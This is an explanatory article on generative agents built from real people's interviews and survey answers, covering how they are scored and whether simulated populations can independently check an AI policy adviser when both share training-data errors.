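# Generative agents built from interviews with real people, and whether they can check an AI adviser

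## Why simulated people are used to test policy advice, and what a shared source of error means

Generative agents are computer programs that imitate how people answer questions and act. Researchers have begun to base them on real individuals. They give a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a long interview with one person or that person's past survey answers, and ask it to answer as that person would. A thousand such agents make up a simulated population, and a researcher can ask them questions that the real people were never asked. One proposed use is to check policy advice. An AI adviser recommends a measure, and researchers use the simulated population to estimate how the public would respond. But if the adviser is also a language model, its training text will overlap heavily with that of the model behind the agents, so both can be wrong in the same way.

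### A tax schedule nobody has paid

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) had a language model set income tax rates for a hundred simulated workers. The workers' earning power was drawn from a distribution fitted to the 2023 American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau household survey, and each worker had a short written biography. One biography describes a 32-year-old founder of a small technology company who feels that higher taxes punish success. Each worker agent received its income and tax bill and chose its weekly hours. The model setting the rates, called the planner, played the part of the adviser. It received a summary of incomes and welfare, proposed new rates for the seven federal brackets, and waited a simulated year for the workers to adjust before proposing again. Its final schedule raised the workers' total welfare by 93 per cent over the actual US rates.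 A search among small variations on that schedule found one that raised welfare by 114 per cent over the US rates.

No American has paid tax under either schedule, so the 93 per cent describes only the simulated workers. A government could enact the new rates and observe the results, but it could never observe what would have happened in the same years under the old rates, which economists call the counterfactual. For a small measure, a trial can approximate the counterfactual by introducing the measure in some towns and not in others. A national tax code, or anything without precedent, often allows no such comparison. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists unobservable counterfactuals among the settings in which researchers hope to use simulated people when they cannot get real ones.

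In the tax example, the planner and all hundred workers ran on the same model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. In the seven-bracket experiment, that model also judged whether a worker with a given biography would be content with its taxes. If the model's assumptions about what company founders will tolerate are wrong, the error enters the workers' verdicts. Those verdicts determine whether the planner's proposals succeed, and the planner has no independent information to correct the error. Karten and colleagues list the use of a single model as a limitation and warn that the simulation inherits the model's priors, though they still present the system as a test bed for policy.

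People are already trying language models both as policy advisers and as simulated populations, though few practical uses would link the two roles as closely as testing an adviser's policies on simulated people. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six models as political advisers on real Romanian bills. *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (2026) describes a public web platform on which simulated residents answer questions about a proposed policy. The platform turns their answers into a report, which the operators can use to revise the policy and run it again before any real rollout. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) says such agents might one day predict reactions to public health messages and economic shocks. It contrasts these agents with older agent-based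 models, in which researchers had to write the rules for behaviour by hand.

Businesses have adopted simulated people faster than governments have. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 simulated people to learn how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile, the supplier, claims 85 to 99 per cent accuracy, based on its own figures. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a new study in which such "digital twins" did not yet reproduce the views of the individuals they were modelled on.

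Some uses do not need the agents to be right, because a planner can learn from a scenario that never happens. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), emergency planners worked with a simulated campus crowd of 13,000 agents and changed their volunteer training and evacuation procedures as a result, without treating any run as a forecast. Checking an adviser is more demanding, because the simulated answer has to count as evidence of what real people would do.

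### Language models, training and prompts

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which a model will assign a high probability to "home" and a low one to "bananas". Changing "come" to "eat" reverses the two.

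The probabilities come from training. A developer runs the program over a large body of text, the training corpus, and adjusts the program's internal numbers until its predictions fit the text. GPT-3, the model that Argyle and colleagues used, had 175 billion such numbers and a training corpus of more than 45 terabytes. Most developers then train the model further, on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, to make it helpful, polite and careful about certain subjects. This later training also shapes the opinions the model expresses, because raters prefer some answers to others.

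A prompt is the text that a user gives the model when using it. It changes how likely different continuations are without changing the model's internal numbers. Researchers usually create simulated people through prompts. They write a description of someone, add a question, and record the model's output. Here, an agent's base model means the model before any personal data is added, though elsewhere the term often means a model before its later training. The base model fills in whatever the description leaves open, based on its corpus and later training.

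### From types of people to particular people

Argyle and colleagues started from the common complaint that language models reproduce the prejudices in their training text. They proposed that a model contains many biases, each belonging to some group, and that the right prompt can select among them. They took thousands of real respondents from American election surveys, wrote a first-person backstory for each with details such as race, sex, age, income and party, and had GPT-3 answer in that character. They called the result a "silicon sample".

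People who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so a model's unprompted answers will lean towards the views of those who write most. If the backstories come from a nationally representative survey, the mix of people is already right, and the model only has to supply how each type of person answers. In one test, human readers guessed that a person had written 61.7 per cent of the word lists written by people and 61.2 per cent of those written by GPT-3.

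Such agents, which are given only a person's attributes, are called demographic agents. Argyle and colleagues noted that their claim was about groups and did not imply that a model could simulate a specific individual. Later work found weaknesses even for groups. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) reports that Bisbee and colleagues showed in 2024 that simulated survey answers can match broad averages but vary too little between respondents, and that the answers change with the wording of the prompt.

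A second line of work came from the study of games and interactive software. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, filled a small virtual town with 25 characters, each starting from one paragraph of invented biography. The software recorded what happened to each character, periodically condensed the records into general conclusions, and drew up plans from them. When the researchers gave one character the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party, invitations spread through the town and several characters turned up at the right time. The researchers tested whether the behaviour looked believable, which is a much easier test than a comparison with real people. No such comparison was possible, because the characters had no real counterparts. Even so, one common fault was that characters took on an overly formal manner from the underlying language model, whatever their biographies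 said.

Anchored agents, which are built from real individuals, combine the two lines of research. Each agent's prompt contains what one real person said, rather than a list of attributes or an invented paragraph. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes agents built from interviews with 1,052 Americans. Because each agent has a living counterpart, researchers can score it against that person's own answers. They hope that a person's own account leaves less for the base model to fill in.

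### What agreement is worth

Suppose an adviser predicts that a measure will be popular and the simulated population agrees. How much this should raise confidence in the prediction depends on how often the population would agree with the adviser if the adviser were wrong. If it agrees with a correct adviser nine times in ten and a mistaken one three times in ten, agreement is three times as likely when the prediction is right, so it is useful evidence. If it instead agrees with a mistaken adviser eight times in ten, agreement is nearly as likely when the prediction is wrong, so it is almost no evidence.

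An AI adviser and a simulated population may make the same mistakes because their models learned from the same body of text. When most of what people have written about a policy rests on the same false assumption, both models have absorbed it. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports that language models systematically fail on policy cases in which published research reached a counter-intuitive result. The adviser and the simulated population could easily fail together on such cases, where a decision-maker most needs an outside check.

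Research on other uses of language models gives this worry some support. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied models that judge which of two texts is better, and found that ten of them carried about as much independent information as three or four would. They name shared training data and shared methods of later training as possible reasons, but their experiments do not isolate the cause. Judging texts is also a different task from standing in for a person. Better models may not fix the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the mistakes of more accurate models overlap more.

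Adding more models does not correct a mistake they all share. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) makes this point about models that rate how exposed jobs are to AI. If every model has learned the same public account of which jobs are exposed, averaging their ratings leaves the account's errors in place, and the models will not disagree in a way that reveals them. The paper adds that the workers whose reports served as the check may have picked up the same account. Human answers are therefore not necessarily independent either, at least when the question is about a fact rather than the respondent's own opinion.

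Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If the adviser and the simulated population give different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong, even if they share a source of error.

### Breaking a shared error and narrowing it

An error here is a prediction minus the truth. Suppose 40 per cent of a city's drivers would give up their cars under a road charge. An adviser that predicts 60 per cent has an error of +20 points, and a simulated population that yields 56 per cent has an error of +16. Someone who compares only the two predictions sees a four-point gap and can't tell that the adviser is off by 20 points.

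The shared error is the part of the simulated population's error that the adviser also makes, on the same question and in the same direction. On a single question, the overlap could be a coincidence. Over many questions, a shared error means that the population tends to be too high or too low in the same places as the adviser. The table gives invented errors, in percentage points, for four predictions. The last two columns show two possible results of replacing demographic agents with anchored ones.

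| Predicted share of people who would | Adviser | Demographic agents | Anchored agents, if the link narrows | Anchored agents, if the link breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| give up their car under a road charge | +20 | +16 | +8 | +6 |
| retire later for a larger pension | −20 | −16 | −8 | +6 |
| buy fewer soft drinks under a sugar tax | +10 | +8 | +4 | −6 |
| move house for a housing grant | −10 | −8 | −4 | −6 |
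| Average size of error | 15 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Both sets of anchored agents are off by six points on average, half as much as the demographic agents, so the two sets would get the same score on a test that measured only average error. But the narrowed errors still rise and fall exactly with the adviser's errors, while the errors in the last column are unrelated to the adviser's.

Narrowing the shared error makes the check more useful. On the road charge, the gap between adviser and population grows from four points to twelve, so the check reveals three-fifths of the adviser's error instead of one-fifth. But the gap still understates the adviser's error on every question, so anyone who takes it at face value will trust the adviser too much each time. When the adviser's and population's errors are no longer linked, the gap is sometimes too small and sometimes too large, and it doesn't consistently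 favour the adviser.

The size of a shared error is therefore different from its correlation, which measures how consistently two sets of errors move together. Anchoring can halve the shared error without changing the correlation. A low correlation can also mislead. If the adviser and the simulated population both overstate every answer by about ten points, their errors barely vary from one answer to the next, so the correlation may be close to zero even though nearly all of the error is shared. *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, isolates a component of error like this, which is common to all the simulating models and constant across countries. It distorts an estimate for one country but cancels out when researchers compare two, and agreement among the models can hide it.

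Basing each agent on an interview with a real person may change the simulated population's errors, but it leaves the adviser unchanged. This removes the link between their errors if the population's remaining errors are unrelated to the adviser's and there is no shared constant bias. It only weakens the link if the remaining errors are smaller but still in the same direction as the adviser's. Real results may well fall between these two cases, and may differ from one kind of question to another.

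Researchers have given three answers to this. The findings of Park and colleagues lend most support to the view that an interview adds information about a person that the training data lack, and so moves the agent away from the model's default. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) is the main source for the sceptical view that agents stay close to their base model even with a rich personal history in the prompt. Hullman and colleagues argue that past resemblance between agents and people, however close, cannot justify a firm conclusion about a new question, and that only fresh human answers can.

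## How an agent is built from one person's interview or survey history, and how it is scored

Park and colleagues first released their study of 1,052 Americans in November 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. It is best known for finding that the agents reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In 2026 the researchers reran the agents on a newer base model, dropped 27 questions from the scoring and gave the paper its present title. Whether a high score supports using such agents to check an adviser depends on why the agents are accurate. An agent can be right because its prompt contains information about the person it represents, or because its base model, like the adviser, has learned what Americans usually answer.

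### The people and the interview

A recruitment firm, Bovitz, found the participants, all adults living in the United States. It used quotas for age, gender, region, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and party so that the sample would resemble the country's population. The researchers signed up 1,300 people in 2024, expecting about a fifth to drop out before the second round, and kept 1,052. However, only 2.3 per cent of the sample had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6 per cent. Democrats made up 35 per cent and Republicans 26 per cent, against a quota of 27 per cent for each.

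An AI interviewer first spoke with each participant for about two hours. The questions came from the American Voices Project, in which sociologists interview a representative sample of Americans for around three hours each. Park and colleagues chose a script written by outsiders so that they could not tailor the interview, even by accident, to the later tests. They shortened it, for instance by cutting the detailed questions about household spending. The script opens with the person's life story and moves through family, neighbourhood, work, the police, politics, race, health, religion and money. Each question has a time limit, such as a little over ten minutes for the life story, about five minutes for political views and fifteen seconds for the highest school grade completed.

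The interviewer is several programs working in turn. A text-to-speech program reads the scripted question aloud, and a speech-recognition program transcribes the reply. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then decides whether to ask a follow-up or go on to the next scripted question. If a participant says she is a dentist, the interviewer moves on. If she mentions growing up in New Hampshire and enjoying nature there, it asks which trails or places she remembers. Language models can miss details in a very long prompt, so GPT-4o receives its own short notes about the person and the latest 5,000 characters of the transcript instead of the whole conversation.

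On average, the program added 82 follow-ups to the 99 scripted questions, so a language model influenced part of what people talked about, though the sociologists' script fixed the topics. Participants spoke about 6,500 words each and the program about 5,400. In a pilot, the researchers compared 25 interviews by the program with 10 by human interviewers and found that agents built from either kind predicted survey answers equally well.

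After the interview, participants filled in web forms. The longest was the core of the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes and habits for half a century with questions on subjects such as government spending, race relations and belief in God. They also completed the Big Five Inventory, 44 statements that yield scores for five personality traits, and played five economic games for real money. In one game, a player divides five dollars with a stranger who has no say in the split. Finally, they took part in five published psychology experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

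### What goes into the prompt

Whenever the researchers ask an agent a question, their software puts the person's entire transcript in the prompt, adds the question and its answer options, and instructs the model to predict which option the person chose.

The 2024 version used GPT-4o as its base model. The researchers first had it write notes on each transcript in the role of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer, with up to twenty observations from each. For one man, the political scientist's notes described a Republican with firm views on immigration who also supported abortion rights and legal marijuana. For each question, the software added the most relevant of the four sets of notes to the transcript. GPT-4o then described the kind of person who would choose each option, gave reasons why this participant might choose it, compared the options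 and chose one.

The revised study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, and drops the expert notes. On 64 of the participants, Park and colleagues compared the original four-step procedure with a minimal prompt at several levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy was 72.3 or 72.4 per cent in every case, so the four-step procedure had no measurable benefit, at least with this model.

The agents in the main comparison differ in the personal information they receive. A demographic agent receives a few first-person sentences giving ideology, party, race, gender and age. A persona agent receives a short paragraph in which the participant described themselves as if to a stranger. In one, a 20-year-old New Yorker mentions liking sports and nature and valuing family. A survey agent receives the participant's answers to the General Social Survey and the Big Five Inventory, an interview agent receives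 the interview transcript, and a combined agent receives both. All five answer the same questions with the same base model, so a gap between their scores reflects the personal information in the prompt.

### Keeping the answers out of the prompt

A survey agent could score perfectly by copying the participant's answer from its prompt, so the researchers remove the question being predicted. Closely related questions remain, so an agent predicting a participant's view of sex before marriage still sees that participant's view of sex between teenagers of 14 to 16. A stricter method removes the whole block of the survey that contains the question. The choice of method matters when comparing survey agents with interview agents. In 2024, the survey agents, which also had the person's game results, were tested without the whole block and scored well below the interview agents. In the 2026 main comparison,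 only the question itself is removed, and the two types of agent score about the same.

Survey agents have another advantage because the answers in their prompt come from the same round as the answer they must predict, so anything temporary, such as a bad week, can affect both. When Park and colleagues scored the agents against answers given two weeks later, the survey agents' scores fell by 1.6 percentage points and the interview agents' by 0.9.

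An interview agent may be tested on a survey question that the interviewer already asked. For example, the General Social Survey asks whether the respondent's mother ever worked for pay for as long as a year while the respondent was growing up, and the interview script asks nearly the same thing. The agent can find the answer in the interview transcript, so getting it right isn't evidence that the agent can predict answers it hasn't been given.

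To find such duplicates, the researchers paired every survey question with every interview question, 54,694 pairs in all, and used another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, to flag pairs that covered the same information. They checked each flagged pair by hand and identified 24 survey questions to drop. A manual review of the doubtful cases found two more. A human coder then checked 500 pairs, weighted towards those where the model's output was uncertain, and found one more. Most of the 27 concern fixed facts such as birthplace, race, marital status and parents' schooling, but they also include party affiliation and astrological sign, the latter because the interviewer asks for a date of birth.

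The interview agents running on Opus 5.5 choose the participant's own answer 72.4 per cent of the time on all 177 survey questions, and 69.4 per cent of the time on the 150 left after screening. The researchers had committed in advance to scoring the full set, so the screening departed from their plan, and it lowered their result. It removes only survey questions that match an interview question in substance. A participant may still have volunteered an answer elsewhere in the two-hour interview, and a later analysis found the answer stated outright for about a tenth of the remaining questions.

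### Building an agent from survey answers alone

Two-hour interviews are costly, and the transcripts are too private to publish. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, instead built agents entirely from survey answers and released the data. They asked an American sample 500 questions over three weekly waves, starting in January 2025. Of the 2,509 people who finished the first wave, 2,058 stayed to the end. Each spent about two and a half hours on the survey and was paid $37.

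The prompt for each agent is a plain text record of 412 of those questions, with the options and the person's answers. Of these, 279 belong to personality scales, 85 test reasoning and knowledge, 34 concern economic preferences such as attitudes to risk, and 14 cover demographics. The other 88 questions are held out of the prompt. Forty ask whether the person would buy a given product at a given price, and 48 come from sixteen classic experiments on errors of judgement. A fourth wave, two weeks after the third, repeated those 88 to measure how consistently people answer.

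The agents therefore have to predict choices from self-descriptions, which is a larger inference than predicting the answer to one opinion question from another. Toubia and colleagues tried twelve versions, varying the base model, the format of the record and the instructions. In one they gave the model only a summary of each person, and in another they trained it further on 500 examples. All scored between 67.9 and 71.9 per cent. The version they analysed in detail, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, scored 71.7 per cent.

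### Two meanings of accuracy

That 71.7 per cent and the 69.4 per cent for the interview agents measure different things. For the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if it exactly matches the option the person chose. Toubia and colleagues use exact matching for yes-or-no questions and give partial credit elsewhere. They take the distance between the predicted and the real answer, divide it by the range of the scale and subtract the result from one. If someone answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the agent predicts 4, the distance is 2 and the range is 6, so the prediction scores 67 per cent, whereas exact matching would give it zero.

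Partial credit also raises the scores of careless predictions. Random guessing scores 59.2 per cent on the Twin-2K-500 questions. For the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues estimate it at 27 per cent, or one divided by the average number of options, 3.7. The true figure is somewhat higher because some questions have only two options, but it is still clearly below the Twin-2K-500 figure.

For personality scores and sums of money, Park and colleagues also report the mean absolute error. They rescale the game results to run from 0 to 1, then average the size of the gap between prediction and truth across items. Partial credit in Twin-2K-500 is one minus this error, so an average error of 0.2 becomes an accuracy of 80 per cent.

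### What "85 per cent as accurate" means

People do not answer consistently either. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues gave the same answer to the 150 screened questions 79.5 per cent of the time when asked again after two weeks. This test-retest agreement is the yardstick for normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = agent's accuracy ÷ the person's own test-retest agreement

An agent with a normalised accuracy of 1 matches a person's first answers as often as that person's second answers do. On the unscreened questions, the 2024 agents got almost a third of the answers wrong. Their accuracy of 68.9 per cent, compared with a test-retest agreement of 81.3 per cent, gave a normalised accuracy of 85 per cent.

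The 85 per cent score should be compared with a simple baseline. A program that gave all 1,052 people the most common answer in the sample to each question would be right 59.3 per cent of the time on the screened questions. Dividing that by 79.5 per cent, the accuracy of people's own retest, gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.75. The GPT-4o agents that received only demographics scored lower, at 0.71. The program has an advantage over them because it uses the sample's survey answers, which also means it could not be used on a policy question that no one has asked yet. Even so, a normalised accuracy near 0.75 is the practical starting point for judging the agents.

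The Twin-2K-500 scores follow the same pattern. The table shows scores for the interview agents on Opus 5.5 and the main version of the Twin-2K-500 agents, alongside each study's own crude method. The last row shows what share of the gap between the crude method and test-retest agreement the agents close.

| | General Social Survey, exact match | Twin-2K-500, partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Crude method | 59.3% (commonest answer) | 59.2% (random guess) |
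| Agents | 69.4% | 71.7% |
| Test-retest agreement | 79.5% | 81.7% |
| Crude method, normalised | about 75% | about 72% |
| Agents, normalised | 88% | 88% |
| Share of the distance covered | about 50% | about 56% |

Dividing one average by another, as for the 75 per cent, only approximates the published measure. Park and colleagues compute a ratio for each person and then average the ratios. Suppose one participant repeats 90 per cent of her answers and her agent matches 63 per cent, a ratio of 0.70, while another repeats 60 per cent and his agent also matches 60 per cent, a ratio of 1. The average ratio is 0.85, but the average accuracy divided by the average agreement is 0.82. Inconsistent people raise the score, but the effect is small in the real data. For the interview agents on Opus 5.5, dividing the averages gives 87 per cent and averaging the ratios gives 88.

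Normalised accuracy can exceed 1, because an agent can be more consistent than the person it models. If a person answers a question "agree" four times in five and "disagree" otherwise, two of her answers given at different times will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An agent that always predicts "agree" will match her answers 80 per cent of the time, for a normalised accuracy of about 1.18.

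The 85 per cent figure was widely repeated without the numbers behind it. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, the university's announcement, stated the comparison with people's retest correctly but left out the raw accuracy. It presented the agents as a future test bed for policy on problems like climate change and pandemics. Toubia and colleagues cite the 85 per cent as the main evidence that such agents are promising. The revised study gives no single figure in its place. On the screened questions, the GPT-4o agents score 0.83 and the Opus 5.5 agents 0.88. The researchers have moved the normalised values to the supplement, and the main text now gives raw accuracy next to test-retest agreement, which they consider easier to understand.

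### Correlation across questions and across people

The first and revised versions also report correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1. These depend heavily on which two sets of numbers the researchers compare. They can take one person and check whether the agent gives high answers on the questions where the person does, or take one question and check whether the people who give high answers have agents that do too. In the invented example below, four people rate their agreement with four statements from 0 to 10. Each cell shows the person's answer and then the agent's.

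| Statement | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents deserve respect | 10 / 10 | 10 / 8 | 8 / 10 | 8 / 8 | 0 |
| I follow the news | 8 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 8 / 8 | 6 / 8 | 0 |
| I would move abroad for work | 5 / 5 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 3 | 0 |
| A small bribe can be acceptable | 1 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 0 |
| Correlation across questions | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.83 | |

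The agents look excellent down each column, because they rate respect for parents high and bribery low, as everyone does. But their answers are useless for comparing people along a row, because they don't help to tell who agrees more with any of the statements. The other scores don't reveal this problem. Half the predictions match exactly, and the average gap is one point out of ten, which would count as 90 per cent accuracy in Twin-2K-500. A language model could produce answers like these from general knowledge of what people think, without using the interviews.

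Park and colleagues calculate their main correlations separately for each person, across questions. For personality, they compare only five numbers per person, the trait scores. Most people share the same broad profile. In the Twin-2K-500 sample, for example, agreeableness averages 4.0 on a five-point scale and neuroticism 2.7. An agent that gave everyone this average profile would therefore correlate well with many people. The interview agents' correlation of 0.83 on personality reflects both this shared profile and whatever the agents have picked up about the individual.

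For the economic games, too, each person contributes only five numbers. The interview agents' average correlation was 0.66 in the 2024 version and is 0.51 in the revised one, with the same base model. The average is unstable partly because about 12 per cent of participants played certain games identically both times. The researchers average correlations on a transformed scale that gives very heavy weight to values close to 1, so a small group of perfectly consistent people can dominate the result. The revised supplement adds correlations across people for each game.

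### Scores for groups

A government considering a road charge cares more about how many people would give up their cars than about whether an agent matches Ana. Both studies include tests of group responses, in which researchers give each group a different version of a story or task and measure the difference in their responses. In the 2024 version of the study by Park and colleagues, the human participants showed the published effect in four of five experiments, and the interview agents showed it in the same four. Across all five, the sizes of the agents' effects and the human effects had a correlation of 0.98.

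That correlation is high despite large errors because it measures whether larger human effects go with larger agent effects, not whether their sizes match. One experiment tested whether people who feel powerful are less trusting. The human effect was 0.33, measured in units of the spread between individuals, and the agents' effect was 2.97, nine times as large. In two other experiments, the agents overstated the effect more than threefold. The 0.98 is due mostly to one very large effect, concerning blame for intentional harm. The agents were mostly right about whether a treatment mattered but badly wrong about the size of its effect, which most policy advice needs to estimate.

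Toubia and colleagues found that the agents' errors all went in the same direction. They asked people and agents whether they would accept a vaccine that carries a 5 per cent risk of death to prevent a flu that kills 10 per cent of those who catch it. About 45 per cent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 per cent of the agents. The researchers suggest that the agents' answers may reflect more trust in the medical profession than people have. An AI adviser with the same bias would make the same error.

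## The case that an interview adds what the training data lack

The prompts behind the vaccine answers contained little information about how much each person trusted doctors. In the interview script that Park and colleagues used, the interviewer says that some people are excited about vaccination and others less so, asks how the participant feels, and then asks which sources of information about vaccines the participant trusts. An agent built from that interview has the person's answers in its prompt, so the base model has less need to rely on a general assumption about Americans and medicine.

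The main argument for interviews is that they contain information that neither the agent's base model nor the adviser learned in training. A demographic agent's prompt might describe a 50-year-old white man who is conservative and a strong Republican. The base model learned in training how such a man probably feels about a new tax, and an adviser trained on similar text learned it too. Interviews add details that are specific to one person. One participant told the interviewer that they no longer trusted banks, given the way banks had been going, and tended to use credit unions. Another had grown up in a rural town with more cows than people, had been depressed for most of high school after an untreated head injury, and now part-owned the business where they had started out. The researchers have not released the transcripts, so no developer could have gathered these remarks from the web.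 When such a remark changes an agent's answer, the change rests on evidence that was not in the adviser's training data.

Park and colleagues also argue for interviews over questionnaires, because a questionnaire covers only what its designers thought to ask. In an interview, people choose what to dwell on and the interviewer follows up, so facts come out that nobody planned to measure.

To check a policy prediction, though, the interviews have to change the total as well as the individual answers. Suppose a base model predicts that 60 of 100 drivers would give up their cars under a road charge, when only 40 would. The interviews might reveal that 20 of the 60 work night shifts when no bus runs, or drive a disabled parent to hospital. Their agents switch to "no" and the estimate falls to 40. But the interviews might instead correct 10 agents from "yes" to "no" and 10 others from "no" to "yes".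 The agents then match 20 more people, and the total is still 60. So the argument needs evidence that anchored agents match individuals better and that their averages move towards people's averages, both of which Park and colleagues measured.

### Accuracy on attitudes and personality

The table gives the scores of the agents running on Claude Opus 5.5. The survey column covers the 150 General Social Survey questions left after screening for duplicates. The personality columns cover the five trait scores from the Big Five Inventory, with the average error measured on a scale from 1 to 5.

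| What the agent receives | Survey questions, exact match | Personality, correlation | Personality, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic attributes | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Short self-description (persona) | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| The person's own retest | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.30 |

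Demographic agents barely beat the 59.3 per cent achieved by always giving the sample's most common answer. Park and colleagues also tried the most common answers from the published 2022 General Social Survey, which matched their participants 56.3 per cent of the time on the 132 questions they could compare. A language model may well have learned such published results in training, so 56 per cent is a rough estimate of how well it could match participants using only public knowledge of Americans in general. Knowing someone's age, race, gender, ideology and party adds a few points. Compared with the demographic agents, a two-hour interview adds nine points, and an interview together with survey answers adds twelve, which is about two-thirds of the gap between those agents and people's own consistency.

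The persona agents failed even though they too contain a real person's own words. What someone would tell a stranger in a paragraph (where they live, that they value their family, that they like nature) seems to have little bearing on what they think about courts or welfare spending. The amount of text matters less than whether it is relevant to the question. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, the interview agents still scored 67.1 per cent, keeping about three-quarters of their lead over demographic agents. Most of the gain comes from the facts people gave, and very little from their manner of speaking, since replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries of those facts lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent.

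Interview agents do better than survey agents on background and work and on religion, class and well-being, but worse in the sections about attitudes. This may be because a person's answer about one kind of government spending is a good guide to their answer about another. Combined agents beat both in every section of the survey. Part of that lead reflects the day on which people filled in the survey, since the combined agents' lead over the interview agents shrinks from 3.3 points to 2.2 when both are compared with the answers participants gave two weeks later.

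When the advice concerns policy, a person's reaction to a proposed measure is an attitude, and their earlier survey answers about their attitudes help predict it more than their life story does. The interview itself therefore deserves less credit than the case for it sometimes implies. The argument about private evidence still holds, because survey answers linked to a particular person are normally not in any training corpus either.

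The personality correlation rises from 0.73 for demographic agents to 0.86 for combined agents, but much of any such correlation reflects a profile that most people share. Average error is a stricter test. Predicting the sample's average traits for every participant gives an error of 0.65, the same as the demographic agents' error, so the demographic description adds nothing on this measure. Combined agents cut the error to 0.47, which closes about half the gap to the retest error. Interview agents alone close about a quarter of it, although their correlation is as high as the survey agents'. Perhaps a two-hour interview shows that someone is more anxious than outgoing, but not which number they would tick.

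Better prediction did not extend to the economic games, where extra personal information brought no improvement.

### Six distortions in the survey answers

Individual accuracy doesn't guarantee that a thousand agents together look like a thousand people. Park and colleagues therefore took six faults that earlier researchers had found in simulated survey answers and measured each one for demographic agents, combined agents and the participants. (They also measured two distortions in the games and experiments.)

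| Distortion | Demographic agents | Combined agents | People | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between distributions, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of variation along one dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
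| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |

Mean bias is the gap between the agents' average answer and the people's average answer, measured in standard deviations of the people's answers and ignoring whether the agents are too high or too low. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, a bias of 0.31 would amount to roughly 15 percentage points and 0.16 to about 8. This row matters most for checking an adviser because a policy prediction is usually an average, such as the share of people who would comply, support the measure or move house. Halving the error is a real gain, but an error of 8 points would still put many close predictions on the wrong side of a majority.

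Compressed variance means that agents differ from one another less than people do. Demographic agents' answers have 70 per cent of the human spread, so a town simulated with them contains too few people with unusual views. The combined agents recover more than half of the missing spread.

Agents' answers could have the right average and spread but still be distributed differently from people's. For example, they could cluster at both ends of a scale where people's answers trail off on one side. The distance between distributions measures this difference as the average number of steps the agents' answers would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of people's answers. If 31 in every 100 agents had to move one step, say from "agree" to "strongly agree", the distance would be 0.31.

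The remaining rows show how closely answers to different questions are related. Real opinions are loosely connected, so knowing someone's view on gun permits helps only a little in predicting their view on school spending. Ignoring the sign, the average correlation between two questions is 0.12 among the participants and three times that among demographic agents. A related fault is dimensionality collapse, measured here by the first principal component, the single score that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between respondents. It accounts for 14 per cent of the variation among people and 43 per cent among demographic agents, almost as though one factor determined most of each agent's opinions. The last row suggests that this factor is left-right ideology, which attitudes track more than twice as closely among demographic agents as among people. Researchers call this ideological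 sorting.

This behavior is to be expected from demographic agents, because their prompts differ only in a few attributes, two of them political, and the model has nothing else on which to base disagreement between them. A private interview adds other details, such as a conservative's disabled brother or a liberal's bad experience with a union. The case for interviews looks strongest here, because the three faults in how answers relate to one another are also the ones that combined agents correct most. If a policy adviser assumed that opinion on a measure would divide neatly by party, combined agents could reveal disagreement within parties that demographic agents would hide.

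None of the six reaches the human value, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the combined agents all exclude it. The percentages in the last column can make the remaining gap look smaller than it is. For example, the combined agents close 60 per cent of the gap in correlation between questions, but their correlation is still about 75 per cent higher than people's.

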